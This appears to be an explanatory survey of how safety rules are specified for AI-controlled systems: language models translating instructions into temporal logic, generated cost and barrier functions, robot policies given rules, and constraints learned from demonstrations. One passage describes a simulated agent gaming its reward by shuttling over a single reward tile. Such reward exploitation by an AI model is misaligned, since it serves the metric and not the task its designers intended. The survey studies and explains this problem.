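Automated proving makes it practical to prove many more statements, but it does not help anyone choose the right ones. It may also remove a chance to notice mistakes. Platzer and Quesel found conditions missing from the European train specification because they had to work through the proof. An automated prover can list the conditions a proof depends on, but this helps only if someone who understands the trains reads the list.

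### From a sentence to a formula

A language model can also write the rule itself. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples and asked it to translate English instructions into temporal logic. It got 48% of the translations wrong, close to the logic students' 47% error rate in the earlier experiments, which used different sentences. Some of the errors may be departures from the benchmark's conventions, since a much smaller model trained for this kind of translation gets only about 2% wrong. The benchmark also pairs 114 instructions with conflicting "correct" formulas.

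A wrong formula usually looks as tidy as a right one, so Wang, Luo and colleagues looked for warning signs. They had GPT-5.2 translate each instruction five times. When the five formulas disagreed, 78% of the translations were wrong, but when they agreed, 37.5% were still wrong. They also had one language model translate the formula back into English and another judge whether the meaning was preserved. When a right and a wrong translation were ranked by a combined score, the wrong one came out as more suspicious about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

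The program accepts a formula only if its score is below a threshold, and otherwise declines to give one. It sets the threshold with translations whose correct answers are known. With n such translations and an error budget α, it picks the highest threshold that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) × (share accepted and wrong) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 600 known translations and a budget of 10%, the threshold may accept at most 59 wrong formulas. The budget applies to all instructions, including those the program declines. The program accepted 35% of formulas at this setting, or about 208 in 600, so up to 28% of the accepted formulas could be wrong. That is better than 48% but far too high for a safety rule that nobody reviews.

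Translation is much easier when the target is narrower. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) had GPT-4o fill in a form with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a speed limit and a limit on turning speed. The instructions were the kind people give to household robots, such as "keep 0.25 metres away from cars". In 60 attempts, GPT-4o filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked the user for clarification the other eight. GPT-4o is an older model than GPT-5.2, but it was given simpler sentences and a form that allowed fewer mistakes. A user can also check five fields quickly. However, the form cannot express rules about order, such as closing a jar before lifting it.

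The robot then has to find the object with its camera. A filter simulates possible movements and overrides commands that would break the rule. In simulations with perfect sensors, the robot obeyed the rule in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type. With vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", it never broke the rule but reached its goal in only 60% of runs. The filter samples a limited number of movements over a short period, so it cannot guarantee lasting safety.

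The formula for vague instructions also mixes units. It takes the larger of the robot's distance to the object and the amount by which its speed is under the limit, then subtracts the buffer. If the buffer is 0.5 metres and the limit is 0.3 metres per second, a robot standing still 0.4 metres from the stairs has a margin of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and counts as unsafe. The error would remain even if the language model filled in every field sensibly, because people wrote the formula that uses those fields.

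### Generated costs and barrier functions

Language models that write reward functions usually get feedback from trained agents. A cost function is harder to test this way if failures are dangerous, because the recorded data may contain no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with PROCO, a method that trains an agent from recordings of safe behaviour and a safety rule described in words.

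A language model first writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. The program tests the function on up to 100 recorded unsafe states, and the function must flag all of them. The share of recorded safe states that it flags must also fall within a range the designer chose. If the function fails either test, the language model receives the results and tries again. The program then learns a model of the dynamics from the recordings, simulates what could happen from recorded states, and uses a version of the reachability calculation to find states from which a violation is unavoidable.

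The extra strictness shortens these simulations. The braking vehicle at 20 metres per second and 60 metres from e can no longer stop in time, and even under full braking it passes e after about 4.6 seconds, or 46 steps. If the cost function flags every position within 20 metres of e, the simulation reaches a flagged state after 25 steps, so errors in the learned model have less time to build up. But the method now also rejects a vehicle at the same speed 80 metres from e, which could have stopped 13 metres short of it.

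Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks, using data from which they had removed all violations.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Safety improves substantially, but the agent loses a lot of reward. A task counts as safe if its average cost stays below a small allowance, even if some violations occur. Safety got worse when Xue and colleagues left out either the strictness or the tests on recorded data. Those tests can miss dangers that don't appear in the recorded unsafe states. If all 100 states show collisions with walls, for example, a cost function that doesn't account for people can pass. If no candidate passes, the program uses the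 best one it has.

Asking a language model for a barrier function is riskier, because a function can describe the rule correctly and still fail as a barrier, as h = e − p did for the braking vehicle. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) call the automatic generation of barrier functions by language models unreliable in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*. In their system, the language model specifies only the set of permitted states, and a separate calculation derives the safety condition from a model of the dynamics.

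The calculation estimates the probability Ψ that the system will stay within the permitted set for a given time. If the user accepts a risk of ε, the controller must choose actions for which

expected rate of change of Ψ ≥ −κ(Ψ − (1 − ε))

This is the barrier condition with a probability in place of a distance. With ε = 0.05, κ = 0.5 per second and Ψ = 0.97, the expected probability may fall by at most 0.01 per second. Formulas that describe the same set give the same Ψ, so it no longer matters whether the language model writes e − p or 2(e − p).

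Wang, Deng and colleagues applied this to a simulated car that has to stay in its lane on a slippery road. The language model influences the permitted set and also writes the initial estimate of unknown quantities such as the road's grip. The guarantee concerns the safety probability under the current estimate, so if the initial estimate is for a dry road and the road is icy, the calculated probability will be too high. The language model can use data from each run to correct the estimate, but only for the next run.

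### Rules given to a robot in words or logic

All of these methods convert the rule into something that a separate program can enforce or train against. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the alternative of giving the rule directly to a robot whose policy understands language. It used vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The benchmark has 200 household tasks with rules that people wrote in temporal logic, and an automaton checks the simulator's state at every step.

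In the Jar tasks, the robot must close a jar before lifting it. The rule is

¬lifted W closed

where W is a weaker form of "until" that does not require the jar ever to be closed. With the ordinary "until", a robot that did nothing would break the rule. In the Stack tasks, the robot piles up objects without dropping or toppling any.

Peng and colleagues trained three copies of each of three models on the same demonstrations. One copy received no safety rule, one received the rule in English and one received the rule as a formula. The table shows the share of runs without a violation, counting only runs in which the robot touched a relevant object.

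| Tasks | Model | No rule | Rule in English | Rule in logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | π0.5 | 61% | 74% | 69% |
| Jar | GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 64% | 57% |
| Jar | SmolVLA | 30% | 42% | 33% |
| Stack | π0.5 | 70% | 62% | 63% |
| Stack | GR00T N1.6 | 38% | 31% | 41% |
| Stack | SmolVLA | 22% | 25% | 19% |

In the Jar tasks, stating the rule helped every model, and stating it in English helped more than stating it in logic. In the Stack tasks, neither form helped consistently, and the most reliable model did better without the rule. Even in the best case, the robot broke the rule in more than a quarter of the runs. These models treat the rule as an input that may influence their movements, while a shield built from the same formula would block forbidden movements.

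Counting only runs with contact is important because, before training on the benchmark, the models appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs but completed almost no tasks. In at least half of those "safe" runs, the robot never touched a relevant object. After training, 6% to 21% of the models' successful runs still broke a rule.

The automaton reliably checks the rules it has, but a run that breaks no written rule may still be dangerous. The violations it finds in simulation also correspond poorly to those on real robots. In twelve matched comparisons with a physical arm, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for violations. Human operators judged the physical runs, and the scenes matched only approximately, which may explain part of the difference.

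### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can put the rule into words, but an expert can show how to behave. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) presented an early method for learning constraints from such demonstrations in large, continuous systems. In its illustrative example, an agent earns more reward for reaching its goal sooner and can cross either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but a lion that is missing from the simulator is sitting on it. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge, and the program should infer from this that something is wrong with the lower one.

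The method assumes that the reward is known and that the expert prefers routes with higher reward but doesn't always choose the best one. If r is the total reward of a permitted route, the probability that the expert takes it is proportional to e^(βr), where β measures how consistently the expert picks high-reward routes. Forbidden routes have probability zero. The program searches for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely.

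Suppose the lower bridge has a reward of 5, the upper bridge 3 and a long detour 0, with β = 1. The expert takes the upper bridge ten times out of ten.

| Forbidden routes | Chance of the upper bridge on one trip | Chance on all ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| Lower bridge | 95.3% | 62% |
| Lower bridge and detour | 100% | 100% |

The demonstrations are overwhelming evidence that the lower bridge is forbidden, but almost no evidence about whether the detour is. The detour is slow, so the expert would hardly ever have taken it even if it were allowed. More demonstrations of the same trip do little to settle this if β is high, because a consistent expert avoids the detour whether or not it is forbidden.

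The program therefore needs a preference that does not come from the data. Anwar and colleagues favour the fewest constraints that explain the expert's behaviour, so the detour remains permitted. If a second lion is on the detour, an agent with the same reward as the expert will probably never meet it, but an agent with a different task, such as collecting something along the detour, will meet it.

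In continuous systems, the program cannot list the routes, so it trains an agent under its current guess at the constraint and compares the agent's runs with the expert's. It then makes the constraint stricter in places that only the agent visits, and repeats these steps. In tests with two simulated robots that had to stay out of part of the space, agents trained this way matched the expert.

Anwar and colleagues also transferred a learned constraint to a robot with a different body and to one with two disabled legs. Both robots performed about as well as an expert. Constraints from two simpler methods prevented violations too, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots with no constraint. The researchers could count violations because they had written the true constraint themselves. A designer who uses demonstrations because the rule is hard to write cannot count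 violations this way.

In another test, an agent was supposed to drive laps around a track but could get more reward by moving back and forth over a single reward tile. The expert drove laps, and the learned constraint stopped the agent from exploiting the tile. This is useful, but the fault was in the reward. The method treats any difference between the expert's behaviour and the behaviour that the reward favours as evidence of a constraint, whether the expert was avoiding a danger, following a habit or pursuing something that the reward left out.

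### What the expert's behaviour also reveals about the dynamics

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the same idea to train a barrier function. The method needs the equations of motion, expert demonstrations and a reference controller that pursues the task without regard to safety. It learns which states the expert avoids but the controller would enter, labels simulated runs accordingly and trains the barrier function on those labels. On four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, the barrier function performed about as well as one trained with the true labels.

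Yang and Sibai cite a proof that, under ideal conditions, this kind of learning recovers every state from which failure is unavoidable, rather than just the set of failures. An expert driver of the braking vehicle never passes e and never travels at 20 metres per second with 50 metres left, so the program learns to forbid both. The designer therefore does not have to calculate a safe set. But the learned constraint depends on the expert's brakes as well as the rule, so it will let a vehicle with weaker brakes come too close to e. The plain rule p ≤ e would still be correct for that vehicle. The transfer tests by Anwar and colleagues avoided this problem because their constraint was a limit on position.

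The learned constraint also reflects the expert's habits. A driver who never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared, for passengers' comfort, starts braking at 100 metres or earlier. If the reference controller brakes later, the program will treat the states in between as dangerous. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the learned constraint is then too cautious. Demonstrations of several tasks can help, because different tasks lead the expert to different states. If the driver sometimes has to hurry and brakes at 70 metres, the program learns that this is allowed.

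If a sensor or a person marks the detour as dangerous, the program does not have to infer why the expert avoided it, as it would from a demonstration alone. Kaypak and colleagues assume such a sensor, which labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. A person supervising a robot also gives a warning by stopping it before a collision. Xue and colleagues point out that such a run contains only permitted states, so an algorithm that ignores the reason for the stop will treat the last state as safe. The stop is still only the supervisor's estimate of the danger. For example, a supervisor who halts the vehicle at 20 metres per second, 80 metres from e, marks as dangerous a state from which the vehicle could have stopped by itself.
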